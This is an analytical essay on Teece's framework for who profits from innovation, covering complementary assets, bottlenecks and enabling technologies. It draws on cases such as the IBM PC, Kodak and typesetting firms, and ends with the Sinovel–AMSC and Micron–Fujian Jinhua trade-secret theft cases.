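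Jacobides and colleagues also propose that innovators invest in assets that their innovation will make more valuable. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had made a similar point about Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds. Whitney spent his profits on lawsuits against infringers and died poor about thirty years later. He could have foreseen that the gin would make cotton land more valuable and bought some beforehand. If he had bought 10,000 acres at $2 an acre and the price had risen to $5, he would have made $30,000. Copying would then have helped him, because every pirated gin increased the demand for land.

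The first proposal is risky because a firm that opens up the neighbouring stage can lose power to the firms that come to dominate it. IBM used an operating system from Microsoft and processors from Intel in its personal computer. Jacobides (2018), in *Statement for Promotional Review*, a summary of his own research, recounts how the computer makers then lost power to those two suppliers. Intel and Microsoft had come to dominate stages of production where they were hard to replace, while the makers assembled similar machines from the same parts.

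In the 1990s, carmakers set out to reorganise their industry along the same lines, with suppliers doing much more of the work. Outsourcing increased, but the carmakers kept control and most of the value until at least the mid-2000s. Jacobides explains that this was because they still certified the quality of the whole car and buyers still distinguished cars by their makers. The strategy therefore works for a firm only if its own stage stays hard to replace. Whether it will is much harder to judge at the start than afterwards, and the carmakers had modelled their plan on an industry in which the equivalent firms lost.

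Buying assets before their price rises is also difficult in practice. Teece, who had suggested something similar in 1986, later conceded that it "will not be feasible in many settings". The innovator needs the money while it is also paying for development. It must find someone willing to sell the asset at the old price, and it must guess correctly which asset will become scarce. Whitney could have bought land, but EMI had no comparable market in which to buy a share of GE's sales force.

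### Complements that a product cannot do without

The 1986 framework is about who profits from an innovation that is already worth something. In his 2018 paper, Teece considers innovations that provide their full benefit, or any benefit at all, only if somebody creates or redesigns another technology. He calls this technological complementarity. Factories could not get the full value of electricity until they had electric motors to attach to their machines. A new generation of mobile network needs new chips and handsets before anyone can use it.

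Digital industries have many products of this sort because firms build on one another's systems. An operating system is of little use without programs to run, so a developer without them has a problem even if nobody copies the system. A network operator may hesitate to build until handsets are on sale, while handset makers wait for the network. If each expects the other to hold back, both will, and a technology that could have been profitable never reaches the market. An innovator can make the missing part itself, as Apple did with its phones and their software, but many lack the skill or the money.

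Teece is right that such complements can decide whether a product succeeds, but their owners won't necessarily make much money. If two products are worthless apart, removing either one destroys the whole value. Both owners can equally claim to be indispensable, so the fact that both products are needed doesn't determine how they divide the profit. That depends on whether either owner has competitors.

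A mobile phone needs a network, but Teece concludes that American networks were not a bottleneck, because several companies operated nationwide and competed hard on price. AT&T was the only American network to carry the iPhone for several years, until Apple introduced a version for AT&T's chief rival, Verizon, in 2011.

A phone also needs a processor. Intel had made the processor a bottleneck in personal computers, but no chip maker achieved the same position in phones. The British company ARM licensed its designs to many chip makers, which competed fiercely to supply the handset firms. ARM would have been hard to replace, but it kept its royalties fairly low. Teece identifies Apple's and Google's operating systems as the real bottlenecks, since everybody needed one and only those two companies supplied them.

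The point also applies beyond digital products. Electricity is one of his own examples, and EMI's scanner similarly depended on cheap minicomputers, whose makers did not take over the scanner business.

### Technologies with many uses

Some innovations are useful in so many industries that no firm could own everything they need. *Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021), which Teece co-wrote, calls these enabling technologies. They can be improved and adapted for many purposes. Lasers, for example, are used in both skin treatment and industrial drilling. Teece's original framework assumed a single new product, but an enabling technology may need different factories, salespeople and technical experts in each industry that uses it.

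Echelon, a Californian start-up, launched a networking system called LonWorks in 1990. It could connect the parts of an automatic control system: sensors that take measurements, controllers that determine the response and actuators that carry it out. LonWorks could do this in an office building, a chemical plant or a train, and Echelon tried to sell it for nearly all such purposes. But each industry had its own technical habits and know-how, and Echelon lacked the complementary assets to cover them all. Although tens of millions of devices came to use its standards, Echelon was sold in 2018 for only $45 million.

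Another drawback of serving many markets is that a general version usually suits each one less well than a version designed for it alone. Suppose a laser made only for skin treatment earns its maker $10 million. A general laser could earn $6 million in each of five markets, but its maker can afford the sales and service staff for only one. It would earn $6 million by entering that market itself, or $7.5 million by licensing the laser in all five and keeping a quarter of the earnings. It would have to keep more than a third to out-earn the maker of the skin laser, and its development costs were probably higher. It may also get a smaller share in industries it knows little about, where it is slow to notice infringers.

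An innovator with strong patents can still lose most of the benefit to others if it lacks the factories to use its invention. Pilkington, a family-owned British glassmaker, had a strong patent position in float glass, a process it introduced in 1959. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75% compared with the older plate-glass method. But Pilkington could not build enough factories to use it worldwide, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenue. According to Teece, most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and to consumers.

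For wider evidence, Gambardella and colleagues combined a survey of inventors in Europe with patent records, covering 7,290 inventions. They counted an invention as enabling if later patents in many fields cited it. For narrow technologies whose owners lacked complementary assets, stronger legal protection was associated with slightly more licensing or sale of the invention and slightly less use of it in the owner's own products. They found no significant effect of this kind for enabling technologies, which fits their argument that patents are harder to exploit across many industries.

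Gambardella and colleagues' results for complementary assets are much weaker. Having the assets raised the probability that an owner would use the invention in its own products by 15 or 16 percentage points for narrow technologies and by 17 for enabling ones. We would expect a larger gap if owning these assets had a different effect for enabling technologies. Gambardella and colleagues suspect that their measure of the assets was not independent of the type of technology. That is possible, but their data still give little support to the part of the theory about complementary assets.

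An innovator may not need to own all the complementary assets. Gambardella and colleagues accept that an adaptable technology may depend less on specialized assets than a narrow one. They also note that an innovator who can license in many markets may be able to get better terms by making buyers compete. Owning the complementary assets matters most where someone else already controls a scarce one. In an industry with plenty of capable manufacturers, an innovator with good legal protection can leave the manufacturing to them.

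A thief who wants an enabling technology for a single purpose also needs fewer other assets than a company that sells it for many. A government that stole Echelon's designs to automate its own steelworks would have needed suitable sensors and engineers who understood steelmaking, but not a sales force for office buildings.

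## Who takes the profit, and how well the prediction holds

Suppose an innovation earns $100 a year when someone who knows how to make the product uses a suitable plant. The $100 is rent, the amount left after covering wages, materials and whatever the plant would earn from other work. One plant can serve the whole market. Neither the person with the knowledge nor the plant's owner can earn any of the $100 alone, and how they divide it depends mainly on how easily each could find another partner.

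If one person knows the method and there are twenty suitable plants, he can ask their owners to bid for the work. An owner who asks for $30 loses to one who asks for $20, and the bidding goes on until the winner gets barely more than his plant would earn elsewhere. The person who knows the method keeps nearly all of the $100. If twenty people know the method and there is only one plant, they bid against each other to use it, and its owner gets nearly all of the money.

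When only one person has the knowledge and only one owner has a plant that can use it, the two have to bargain. Each would rather take a dollar than nothing, so any split is possible. An even split seems natural if both can wait, but if the person with the knowledge has a loan due next month, they will probably settle for less.

When many people know the technology and many plants can make it, almost anyone can find a partner and start producing. The producers then compete for customers, and the price falls until none of them earns more than an ordinary return, so the benefit goes to buyers.

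Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel give an example of each outcome and classify the cases by whether the regime is tight or loose and whether the asset is generic or specialized. The table below instead uses how many parties know how to make the product and how many plants can make it, because an asset's price depends on its scarcity.

| | Many suitable plants | One suitable plant |
|---|---|---|
| **One knower** | The knower takes nearly all (a chip designer that hires a factory) | The two bargain (a biotechnology firm and a drug company) |
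| **Many knowers** | Buyers gain through lower prices (a better mousetrap) | The plant's owner takes nearly all (TiVo and the cable companies) |

The chip designer keeps most of the profit only as long as several factories can make its chip.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The bidders must not collude. The knower must be able to describe the method well enough to attract bids without giving it away, which Arrow thought difficult. It must also be impossible to build another plant quickly. If a second plant would take a year to build, the owner of the only one has a strong position for a year.

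A government can in effect make its firms collude. Teece describes countries that let a foreign innovator earn money in their markets only by licensing local firms, and then organise those firms into a cartel. An innovator that could have chosen among twenty plants must then bargain with them as a group. Teece thinks such a country can claim a share of the innovator's worldwide profit only if it has something the innovator needs, such as the cheapest factories. Otherwise it can affect only the profit from sales in its own market.

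How much a thief gains from copying a method depends on how many plants can use it and who owns them. Suppose the innovator and the owner of the only plant have been splitting the $100 a year evenly, and a thief without a plant copies the method. The plant's owner can now make the innovator and the thief bid against each other and keep nearly all of the $100, so the innovator loses almost $50 a year and the thief gains almost nothing. If there are many plants, the thief can hire one, but he then has to compete with the innovator for customers, and most of the benefit goes to buyers. Theft is much more profitable if the thief already owns the only plant, since he can then stop paying the innovator altogether.

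### A thief with a small plant

A thief who has his own plant may earn more if it is small than if it is large. Suppose buyers want 100 units a year and will pay up to $10 for each. The innovator can make all 100 for $6 each, so before the theft it earns $400 a year. The thief has the same design but less experience and worse equipment, so each unit costs him $8.40.

If the imitator can make only 10 units, he sells them at $10 and earns $1.60 on each, or $16. The innovator sells the other 90 and earns $360. It could drive him out by charging just under $8.40, but then it would earn only about $2.40 on each of 100 units, or $240. A smaller price cut would not work, because he would match it and still sell his 10 units. The innovator therefore earns more by letting him stay in the market.

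| Units the thief can make | Thief earns if tolerated | Innovator earns if it tolerates him | Innovator earns if it cuts the price | Innovator's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $16 | $360 | $240 | Tolerate |
| 20 | $32 | $320 | $240 | Tolerate |
| 40 | $64 | $240 | $240 | Either |
| 60 | $96 | $160 | $240 | Cut the price |

If the thief has more than 40 units of capacity, retaliating with the price cut is profitable, and he earns nothing. Limited capacity therefore restricts what he can gain but also protects him from retaliation. A thief with 60 units would be better off if he could convincingly get rid of 25 of them, leaving 35.

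The innovator loses more than the thief gains. If the thief sells 10 units a year, the innovator loses $40 a year and the thief gains $16. The $24 difference is the extra cost of making those units in the thief's worse plant. Buyers gain nothing, because they still pay $10 a unit. They benefit only if the thief is large enough to provoke a price cut, which saves them about $160 a year at the innovator's expense.

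The 40-unit figure depends on the price at which the thief would stop producing. If $1.40 of his unit cost pays for a plant he has already built and cannot resell, he will keep selling at any price above $7. Driving him out would then leave the innovator only about $100, so the innovator would tolerate a thief with up to 75 units. A government subsidy of $1.40 a unit would have the same effect.

The thief earns less if he has to announce his price first and stick to it. With 10 units, he could charge at most $9.60. At any higher price, the innovator would earn more by slightly undercutting him and selling all 100 units than by selling 90 at $10. The thief would make $12 instead of $16, but the limit would still be 40 units.

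A patient innovator might also start a price war against a small thief. If a year of low prices made the 10-unit thief scrap his plant for good, the innovator would give up $120 that year and gain $40 in every later year, recovering the loss after three more years. But the thief would still have the design and could come back when the price rose.

### Owning an asset or contracting for it

In these examples the plant already exists. If someone has to build one for the innovation, the innovator must decide whether to own it or rely on a partner.

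Suppose the plant would cost the equivalent of $60 a year to build and would be useless for anything else. An outside investor builds it and then bargains with the innovator over the $100. By then the investor can't recover the $60, so an even split gives the investor $50, a loss of $10. An investor who foresees this will not build. The innovator could build the plant itself and keep $40, or promise in advance to pay the investor, say, $65 a year and keep $35. Apple made such a promise when it committed to buying Canon's copier engines. Teece warns that these contracts are hard to write and enforce, especially while the design is still changing.

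Because of this problem and the risk of copying, Teece advises innovators to contract for the assets they need when their technology is well protected and suppliers are plentiful, and to own the critical assets when the technology is easy to copy. Universal Oil Products used contracts, licensing the refining processes it developed to oil companies. An innovator that wants to own an asset needs the money and time to get it, and Teece sees no point in building something that imitators can build faster and more cheaply.

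The Dow Chemical Company began making rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s and soon faced many small imitators. Dow had its own factories, but they gave it little protection because its rivals had lower costs. Cardiac pacemakers were also easy to copy, and Teece says the outcome soon depended on who had the best access to specialized marketing.

A partner may also learn the innovator's technology and become a competitor. The biotechnology firm Genentech developed human insulin by genetic engineering, and the drug company Eli Lilly brought it to market in 1982. Genentech later sued Lilly, accusing it of misusing materials Genentech had supplied. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel think that the owner of the complementary assets usually learns more from an alliance than the innovator does. The owner tends to be larger and to have its own researchers, while a small research firm seldom knows much about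 running factories or a sales force.

They nevertheless recommend licensing for an innovator that lacks the assets, has an easily copied product and faces many capable rivals. Teece advises owning the asset, but he would probably agree that such a firm is too late to acquire it. One reason a manufacturer might pay for a licence to something easy to copy is speed. A licence that gets it to market six months before the other copiers is worth up to six months of profit. The innovator has to sell the licence early, because it loses value as the rivals catch up.

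### The IBM PC

The personal computer that IBM introduced in 1981 contained very little new technology. Philip Estridge's team in Boca Raton, Florida, had one year to develop the machine and bought most of it from outside suppliers. The processor came from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. IBM wrote the BIOS, a short program that connects the operating system to the hardware, but Teece calls writing it fairly straightforward. By the end of 1984 the company had shipped more than 500,000 machines.

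Teece attributes this success to the complementary assets that IBM had or quickly gathered. IBM's name assured buyers that somebody would service the machine, and helped get the PC into shops on good terms. Buyers also needed programs, and IBM could not have written enough of them in time, so it published the PC's technical details and other companies wrote them. IBM estimated that at least 3,000 add-on devices and programs were available by mid-1983. It did not own or have contracts with most of the companies that made them.

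The software companies took a risk by writing for a new machine from a single maker. Teece thinks the near certainty that imitators would appear partly reassured them. Programs written for the IBM PC would also run on compatible machines, so the companies would not depend on IBM alone.

Those imitators later took much of IBM's business. Rivals wrote BIOS programs that did the same job as IBM's without copying its code, and they could buy the other important parts from IBM's suppliers. Microsoft was free to sell them the operating system because its licence to IBM was not exclusive. Many companies now assembled PCs, but one company supplied the standard operating system and another was the leading supplier of processors, so profit moved from the assemblers to Microsoft and Intel. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

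When Teece wrote in the 1980s, PC clones had only "somewhat attenuated" IBM's growth. He argued that they did not weaken the lesson of the case, since IBM's return on its investment "must surely have been attractive". He may be right, because the PC was cheap to develop and sold extremely well for several years. But he gives no profit figures, and IBM could have earned a good return in the first few years and still missed most of the industry's later profit.

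IBM's alternatives had drawbacks too. Teece concludes that if IBM had built the PC on its own patented hardware and copyrighted software, it would have had to develop the accessories and a whole library of programs itself. An exclusive licence from Microsoft would have kept the operating system from the clones, but it would also have given software companies one less reason to write programs. IBM may have had to choose between a large share of a small market and a shrinking share of a very large one.

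IBM once owned part of one bottleneck. In 1982 it bought 12% of Intel, the kind of minority stake that Teece suggests for a firm that cannot buy the whole asset. It sold the stake within a few years, before Intel's most profitable period.

The same contract was a great success for Microsoft, a small company that lacked the means to reach millions of business users. The deal gave it credibility and distribution. Microsoft could use IBM's complementary assets without owning them, and it kept the right to sell to everyone else. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel note that Microsoft then defended its lead for more than 25 years.

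### Medical imaging and typesetting

Teece's framework predicts that established firms will do well when a new technology still needs the assets they own. Will Mitchell published an early test of this in 1989, on new kinds of medical imaging equipment. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2013) reports that he found firms with experience in earlier kinds of equipment were more likely to enter the markets for related new kinds. This fits the framework, but it doesn't show whether those firms profited.

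*Death of the Lethargic*, another study of the industry, comes closer to measuring success. It covers 371 established firms in four kinds of imaging between 1953 and 1989, and how they fared after five new kinds appeared. Firms that expanded into a new kind survived longer and gained more market share in their original business than those that stayed out. Owning a sales force was therefore not enough to protect a company that ignored the new technology. By some measures, though, firms that tried to expand and failed did worse than firms that never tried. Stronger companies may have been more likely to expand, in which case the expansion explains less of their success than it seems to.

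Early entry into a new market helped firms in some studies and not in others. Mitchell (1991), in *Dual clocks*, suggests that researchers may have been measuring the timing of entry in the wrong way. He recorded each firm's place among all entrants and, separately, the order in which firms already established in the industry entered. An established company could be sixth into a new market but the first with an existing sales force. If it succeeded, the count of all entrants would make it look like a successful latecomer. Mitchell found that the best time to enter for market share was not necessarily the best time for survival.

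He also warns about survivor bias. A study that includes only the companies that lasted leaves out early entrants that failed, which makes early entry look safer than it was. The same bias can make complementary assets, such as a sales force, look more useful than they are, because companies that had them and still failed may be missing from the records.

Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, follows the makers of typesetting machines, which arrange text for printing, from 1886 to 1990. Covering the industry from its start reduces the problem of survivor bias. The first machines cast letters in hot metal. Three radical changes of technology followed, and each made much of the established firms' technical skill obsolete, but new entrants displaced those firms in only one of these changes.

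Tripsas's interviews suggest that the established firms invested at least as much in research as the newcomers, but their machines performed worse each time. She concludes that they survived largely because of their specialized complementary assets. In Convergence's *New TM Professor Brings Expertise on How Firms Adapt To Technology*, a 2021 interview, she singles out their large libraries of typefaces, which other firms found hard to copy. Printers who changed machines still wanted the same typefaces, so the libraries gave the established firms time to catch up.

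The typefaces kept their value even when other companies made the machines. Adobe, which developed the first commercially successful desktop publishing system, licensed professional typefaces from Mergenthaler Linotype, including some that dated from the 1800s.

This is probably the best historical evidence for the framework, because the established firms had worse technology and mostly survived anyway. But it covers only three changes of technology in one industry, and it doesn't directly measure how much of the profit from each innovation went to each firm.

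### When assets mislead their owners

Kodak had strong complementary assets and a good technical position, but still failed in digital photography. It built the first digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s 40% to 50% of its patents were for digital technology. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012. Polaroid was devoting 42% of its research spending to digital imaging by 1989, and it declared bankruptcy in 2001.

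Wu and colleagues argue that such companies chose versions of the new technology that suited the assets they already had. With Kodak's Photo CD, customers still took pictures on film, and a shop then scanned the negatives onto a disc. This made use of Kodak's film factories and its relationships with shops that developed film. Once people could easily view and send pictures by computer, they no longer needed film or the shops that developed it.

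The choice may have been reasonable when Kodak made it. In Wu and colleagues' model, an established firm can pursue a technology that fits its assets or a more promising one that does not. Suppose the more promising one has a 60% chance of winning. A given research effort yields a product of quality 0.5 if the firm picks the losing technology and 1 if it picks the winner, but the firm's assets raise the quality to 2 if it picks the technology that fits them and that technology wins. The expected quality is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 for the technology that fits and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for the more promising one, so the firm should choose the one that fits, even though it will probably lose.

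The full model adds the cost of research and competition from a new firm that has no complementary assets. If the established firm's assets are weak, it chooses the promising technology. If they are stronger, it chooses the technology that fits them. In part of that range, it spends more on research than the new firm but sells less if the market adopts the other technology. It stays ahead in that case only if its assets are very strong.

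Wu and colleagues admit that this does not explain everything Kodak did, since the company also invested early in electronic image sensors, which could replace film. Tripsas puts more weight on how managers thought. Polaroid had always made its money from film, and its managers would not release a digital camera until it could produce an instant print. Both explanations may be true, since a profitable asset gives managers good reason to believe in the business built around it.

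The lesson for Teece's framework is that an asset protects its owner only if customers still need it after the technology changes. Typefaces met this condition because printers still needed them, while film failed it because most photographers no longer did.

### Evidence from larger samples

Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel review several studies of many firms, rather than single cases, and conclude that the framework "holds up pretty well". Their conclusion is not independent, because one or the other of them co-wrote most of the studies.

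Frank Rothaermel and Charles Hill studied 26 years of data on four industries in which a new technology had made established firms' technical skills obsolete. They judged that the personal computer and the electric arc furnace, which makes steel from scrap, needed only generic assets, while biotechnology and mobile telephony needed specialized ones. The performance of established computer and steel companies declined, while that of established drug and telephone companies improved. Teece's framework predicts this pattern, but with only two industries on each side, many other differences between them could explain it.

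Biotechnology provides the most data because small firms made many of the discoveries while large drug companies controlled clinical trials, manufacturing and sales. According to *Appropriating the Returns from Innovation*, an earlier version of the review, none of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs of 2001 came from an established drug company's own laboratories. Established companies sold or helped to sell five of the ten, and those five accounted for about 56% of the group's $13.2 billion in sales. These figures suggest how often an innovator needed another company's sales force, but they don't show how the partners divided the profit.

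This dependence lessened as the biotechnology firms grew. Rothaermel and David Deeds studied 325 of them and their 2,565 alliances over 25 years, and found that larger firms brought more of the work in-house. In a study of more than 32,000 possible pairings, Rothaermel and Warren Boeker found that a drug company and a biotechnology firm with complementary strengths were more likely to form an alliance when the biotechnology firm was young. A company that can't acquire a complementary asset when it is new may therefore be able to ten years later.

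Licensing follows a similar pattern. Ashish Arora and Marco Ceccagnoli found that when patent protection is strong, firms without specialized assets typically license more of their technology, while firms with them license less. A firm that can use an invention in its own factories has less reason to license it to others. Ceccagnoli also found that investors valued a firm's research more highly, relative to its physical assets, if the firm had strong patent protection or specialized complementary assets. This is evidence about the profit investors expected, rather than the profit firms received, because share prices reflect expectations.

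The European data of Gambardella and colleagues, by contrast, gave little support to the part of the theory about complementary assets.

Few studies divide the money from a product among the firms that made it. Greg Linden, Kenneth Kraemer and Jason Dedrick did so in 2007 for a video iPod, a portable music and video player that Apple sold for $299. They used an expert list of its parts to estimate what each supplier earned. Apple kept about $80, and distributors and shops kept about $75. The most expensive part was a Toshiba hard drive, at about $73, but most of that covered the cost of making it, leaving Toshiba a margin of roughly $20. Final assembly in China cost about $4.

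Apple's design, brand and software were hard to replace, and many factories could assemble the parts, so the division fits the case in which one firm has the knowledge and many have the plants. The figures are gross margins, though, so Apple still had to pay for research and advertising out of its $80, and the shops had to pay rent and staff out of their share. We also cannot learn from one highly successful product how often a firm in Apple's position fails.

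### Can anyone identify the bottleneck in advance?

A sceptic might object that the framework can explain any outcome after the fact. If the innovator profits, it must have controlled the scarce asset, and if it doesn't, somebody else must have. This would be a serious weakness, because an innovator or a thief needs to know before spending any money which asset will be scarce.

The PC gives the sceptic some support. Teece explains IBM's success by the special assets it brought to an ordinary machine, and suggests that its reputation may have been its most valuable cospecialized asset. Rothaermel and Hill class the PC as a technology that needed only generic assets, and use this to explain the decline of established computer companies, of which IBM was the largest. Both descriptions can be defended, because Teece was explaining the first few years and Rothaermel and Hill a longer period. But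 the theory would not have helped an investor much in 1981, because the PC could be classed as needing either kind of asset.

The choice of date can change who seems to have won. Immunex introduced Enbrel, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, in 1998. Sales reached about $750 million in 2001, but the company had not built enough manufacturing capacity to meet demand. Johnson & Johnson's rival drug, Remicade, had closed the gap by 2002, and Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel present this as a case of an innovator losing because it lacked factories. They add that Remicade has since overtaken Enbrel, but their own table for 2008 shows Enbrel with sales of $5.9 billion and Remicade with $3.7 billion. The capacity shortage was temporary, and Enbrel recovered after Amgen, a larger and richer biotechnology company, bought Immunex.

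*How incumbent firms respond to emerging technologies* (Birkinshaw, 2023) makes a similar point about the internet. Online sellers displaced many traditional bookshops, while most established banks added internet services and kept their lead. In hindsight, we can say that customers still needed something the banks had but no longer needed the bookshops' premises. In 1996, however, a leading observer expected the internet to "tear apart banking as we now know it".

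Predictions made before the outcome was known provide a fairer test. In the 1980s, Teece doubted that American companies could succeed in the long run by designing products at home and leaving manufacturing to independent firms in countries such as Japan, Korea, Taiwan and Mexico, because most of the profit would go to the low-cost manufacturers. He had good examples at the time, such as colour television. RCA did most of the work of developing it, but RCA and its American licensees could not manufacture competitively, and others took most of the profit.

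Teece's forecast was wrong about Apple's iPod, although his framework can explain the result. He expected manufacturing to remain the scarce asset, but several firms could assemble the iPod, so none of them could demand much of the profit. Even if the general rule is correct, a forecast based on it can be wrong if the forecaster misjudges which asset will be scarce.

Some of the studies are less open to the sceptic's objection than others. The typesetting firms owned their typeface libraries before each new technology arrived, so Tripsas did not have to invent the asset after seeing who survived, though she did choose to emphasise it afterwards. A stricter study would record, before the outcome is known, how many firms can supply each asset, how long a new supplier would need to provide it and how much switching would cost. It would then check whether the owner of the scarcest asset took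 the largest share of the profit.

Even that method would have missed Microsoft in 1981, when IBM offered PC buyers two other operating systems besides Microsoft's. Microsoft's system became hard to replace only after thousands of programs depended on it, so its scarcity was a result of the PC's success. Assets that take years to build are easier to identify in advance. EMI's managers, for example, could have counted GE's sales and service staff before shipping any scanners to America.

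## Stolen industrial technology: when thieves gained and when they did not

A thief may want to sell products made with the stolen technology, use it himself, or harm its owner. Teece's framework directly covers only the first aim, because it concerns how firms divide the profit from sales. A thief who wants that profit needs what any rival business needs, including customers, service and costs low enough to compete.

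A thief who wants to use stolen technology himself needs only the complementary assets without which it won't work. Suppose an electricity company needs 100 control units. The innovator sells them for $10,000 each, and a local workshop with stolen drawings can make them for $13,000. The workshop could not survive in competition with the innovator. But if the innovator's government bans exports to that country, the electricity company gains from the theft as long as a unit is worth more than $13,000 to it. It needs no sales force, and it loses nothing if somebody else steals the same drawings. It still needs the parts, however, and the drawings are useless if one of those parts is a chip it can neither buy nor make.

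A thief needs the fewest assets when the aim is to harm the owner. Anyone can publish a secret formula, and an air force may find the weak points in a stolen aircraft design without being able to build the aircraft. Victims can also lose far more than a thief gains, as the innovator did in the earlier example of the thief with a small plant. Courts and newspapers usually report the victim's losses, which are a poor guide to whether the thief gained.

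### Sinovel and AMSC

At the start of 2011 Sinovel, a Beijing company, was the second-largest maker of wind turbines in the world. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alternative Energy Watch* (2011) put its market share at 11%, one point behind Vestas of Denmark, and noted that China had installed about half of the world's new wind capacity the year before. AMSC, an American company then called American Superconductor, sold Sinovel electrical controls and the software that ran them. Sinovel accounted for 70% of AMSC's revenue in 2010.

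The software regulated the flow of electricity from a turbine to the grid. A related program kept the turbine running through a brief dip in the grid's supply. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2013 indictment announcement, *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, in March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had agreed to buy more than $700 million of further products and services.

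Dejan Karabasevic headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. According to trial evidence described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets*, two Sinovel employees, Su Liying and Zhao Haichun, persuaded him to join Sinovel and take the software with him. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded the source code (the version of a program that engineers can read and alter) from a computer in Wisconsin. Sinovel then installed software built from this code in several turbines in Massachusetts, whose American builders helped the investigators.

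Sinovel already had almost everything else it needed: factories, a large home market and thousands of turbines that could run the software. Its position was close to that of a thief who owns the only suitable plant and can stop paying the innovator. It also recruited Karabasevic, who understood the code. AMSC had reached the Chinese market mainly through Sinovel and could not quickly replace it.

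In January 2018 a jury in Madison, Wisconsin, found Sinovel guilty on all three counts: stealing trade secrets, conspiring to steal them, and wire fraud. After the theft, AMSC's equity had lost more than $1 billion in value and the company had cut almost 700 jobs, more than half of its worldwide staff. At sentencing that July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, the judge found that the theft had cost AMSC more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss the court found, and $850,000 to other victims.

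An Austrian court convicted Karabasevic in 2011. The American charges against him, Su and Zhao were still pending when Sinovel was convicted in the U.S., according to Raymond (2018), *China's Sinovel convicted in U.S. of trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors said that Sinovel had cheated AMSC out of more than $800 million, but Sinovel must have gained less. It owed $100 million for goods it already had, and gained that amount for as long as it didn't pay. The other $700 million was for products and services it had not yet received, much of which it would have had to get elsewhere. If substitutes cost $500 million, the theft saved it $200 million on those purchases and $300 million in all, or about $240 million after its payment to AMSC. Even this estimate may be too high, because Sinovel's sales soon fell and it would not have needed everything it had ordered.

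Sinovel did badly. By early 2012 its shares had lost half their value since the dispute became public, according to AltEnergyStocks' *A Harsh Winter for Sinovel and China's Wind Industry*. The trade publication Recharge reported that Sinovel expected a second straight annual loss in 2013 and blamed fewer installations, delayed orders and late payments. It made a profit in 2014, then another loss in 2015 as sales fell and maintenance costs rose. The Shanghai stock exchange delisted Sinovel on 2 July 2020, according to the company's notice to shareholders, *关于整理期结束及摘牌后续有关事项安排的公告* (2020). Its shares had closed below one yuan for twenty trading days in a row.

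The theft probably explains only part of this decline. It did hurt Sinovel abroad. BloombergQuint's *Sinovel Must Pay $59 Million as Punishment in Trade Secrets Case* reports that the company had been maintaining turbines in the United States but, according to prosecutors, "fled" the country in 2013 to avoid the case. But the Chinese wind industry was in trouble anyway. Goldwind, a rival not involved in the theft, warned in 2011 that its profit for the first nine months might disappear. Of the 44,500 megawatts of wind capacity that China said it had installed by the end of 2010, more than a quarter was not connected to the grid. Grid connections were a complementary asset that the whole industry was short of, and AMSC's code could not provide them.

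AMSC eventually recovered, reporting revenue of nearly $300 million for the year to March 2026, 34% more than the year before (AMSC, 2026). It has outlasted the company that stole its technology as a listed business, though its shareholders and former employees in 2011 would probably not have considered that a victory.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips hold the data a computer is working on. Micron is the largest American maker of memory chips. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, wanted to make DRAM too, and hired UMC of Taiwan to develop the technology. UMC manufactured chips designed by other companies, but did not make DRAM either.

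UMC hired three people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary: Chen Zhengkun, He Jianting (J.T. Ho) and Wang Yungming (Kenny Wang). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft* describes what UMC later admitted. Chen led the negotiations with Jinhua, while Ho and Wang brought confidential Micron files with them. When UMC's IT department found some of these files on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops that did not connect to the company's network, so that employees could keep using the files without being detected again. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which specify, for example, how small and how close together a chip's features can be.

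Taiwanese authorities later searched UMC's offices. In the same month Chen became president of Jinhua and took charge of its memory factory. Jinhua by then had an experienced manager, a partner with technical knowledge, state backing and a factory close to completion.

Jinhua still depended on foreign machines. On 30 October 2018 the American government put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology covered by export rules. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua) to the Entity List* (2018) says that officials would review applications with a presumption of denial, so they would normally refuse them. The department argued that Jinhua's new capacity, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term survival of American suppliers of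 memory chips for military systems.

*U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News, names Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor as Jinhua's likely equipment suppliers. An analyst called it "pretty much impossible to build a leading-edge fab", or chip factory, without buying from them. Much of their equipment is useful for many kinds of chip, so in Teece's terms it is closer to a generic asset than a specialized one. Teece expected firms to have little trouble getting generic assets, but the American government's export restrictions made this equipment a bottleneck for Jinhua alone, before any court had decided whether the company had stolen anything.

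In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count, which it described as receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It agreed to pay a $60 million fine, serve three years' probation and cooperate against Jinhua. Prosecutors dropped the other charges against UMC, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and said at the time that they would continue to prosecute Jinhua and the three former Micron employees.

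Jinhua was acquitted in February 2024. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets case* reports that Judge Maxine Chesney, who heard the case without a jury, concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. The acquittal is consistent with UMC's plea, since UMC had admitted only its own crime.

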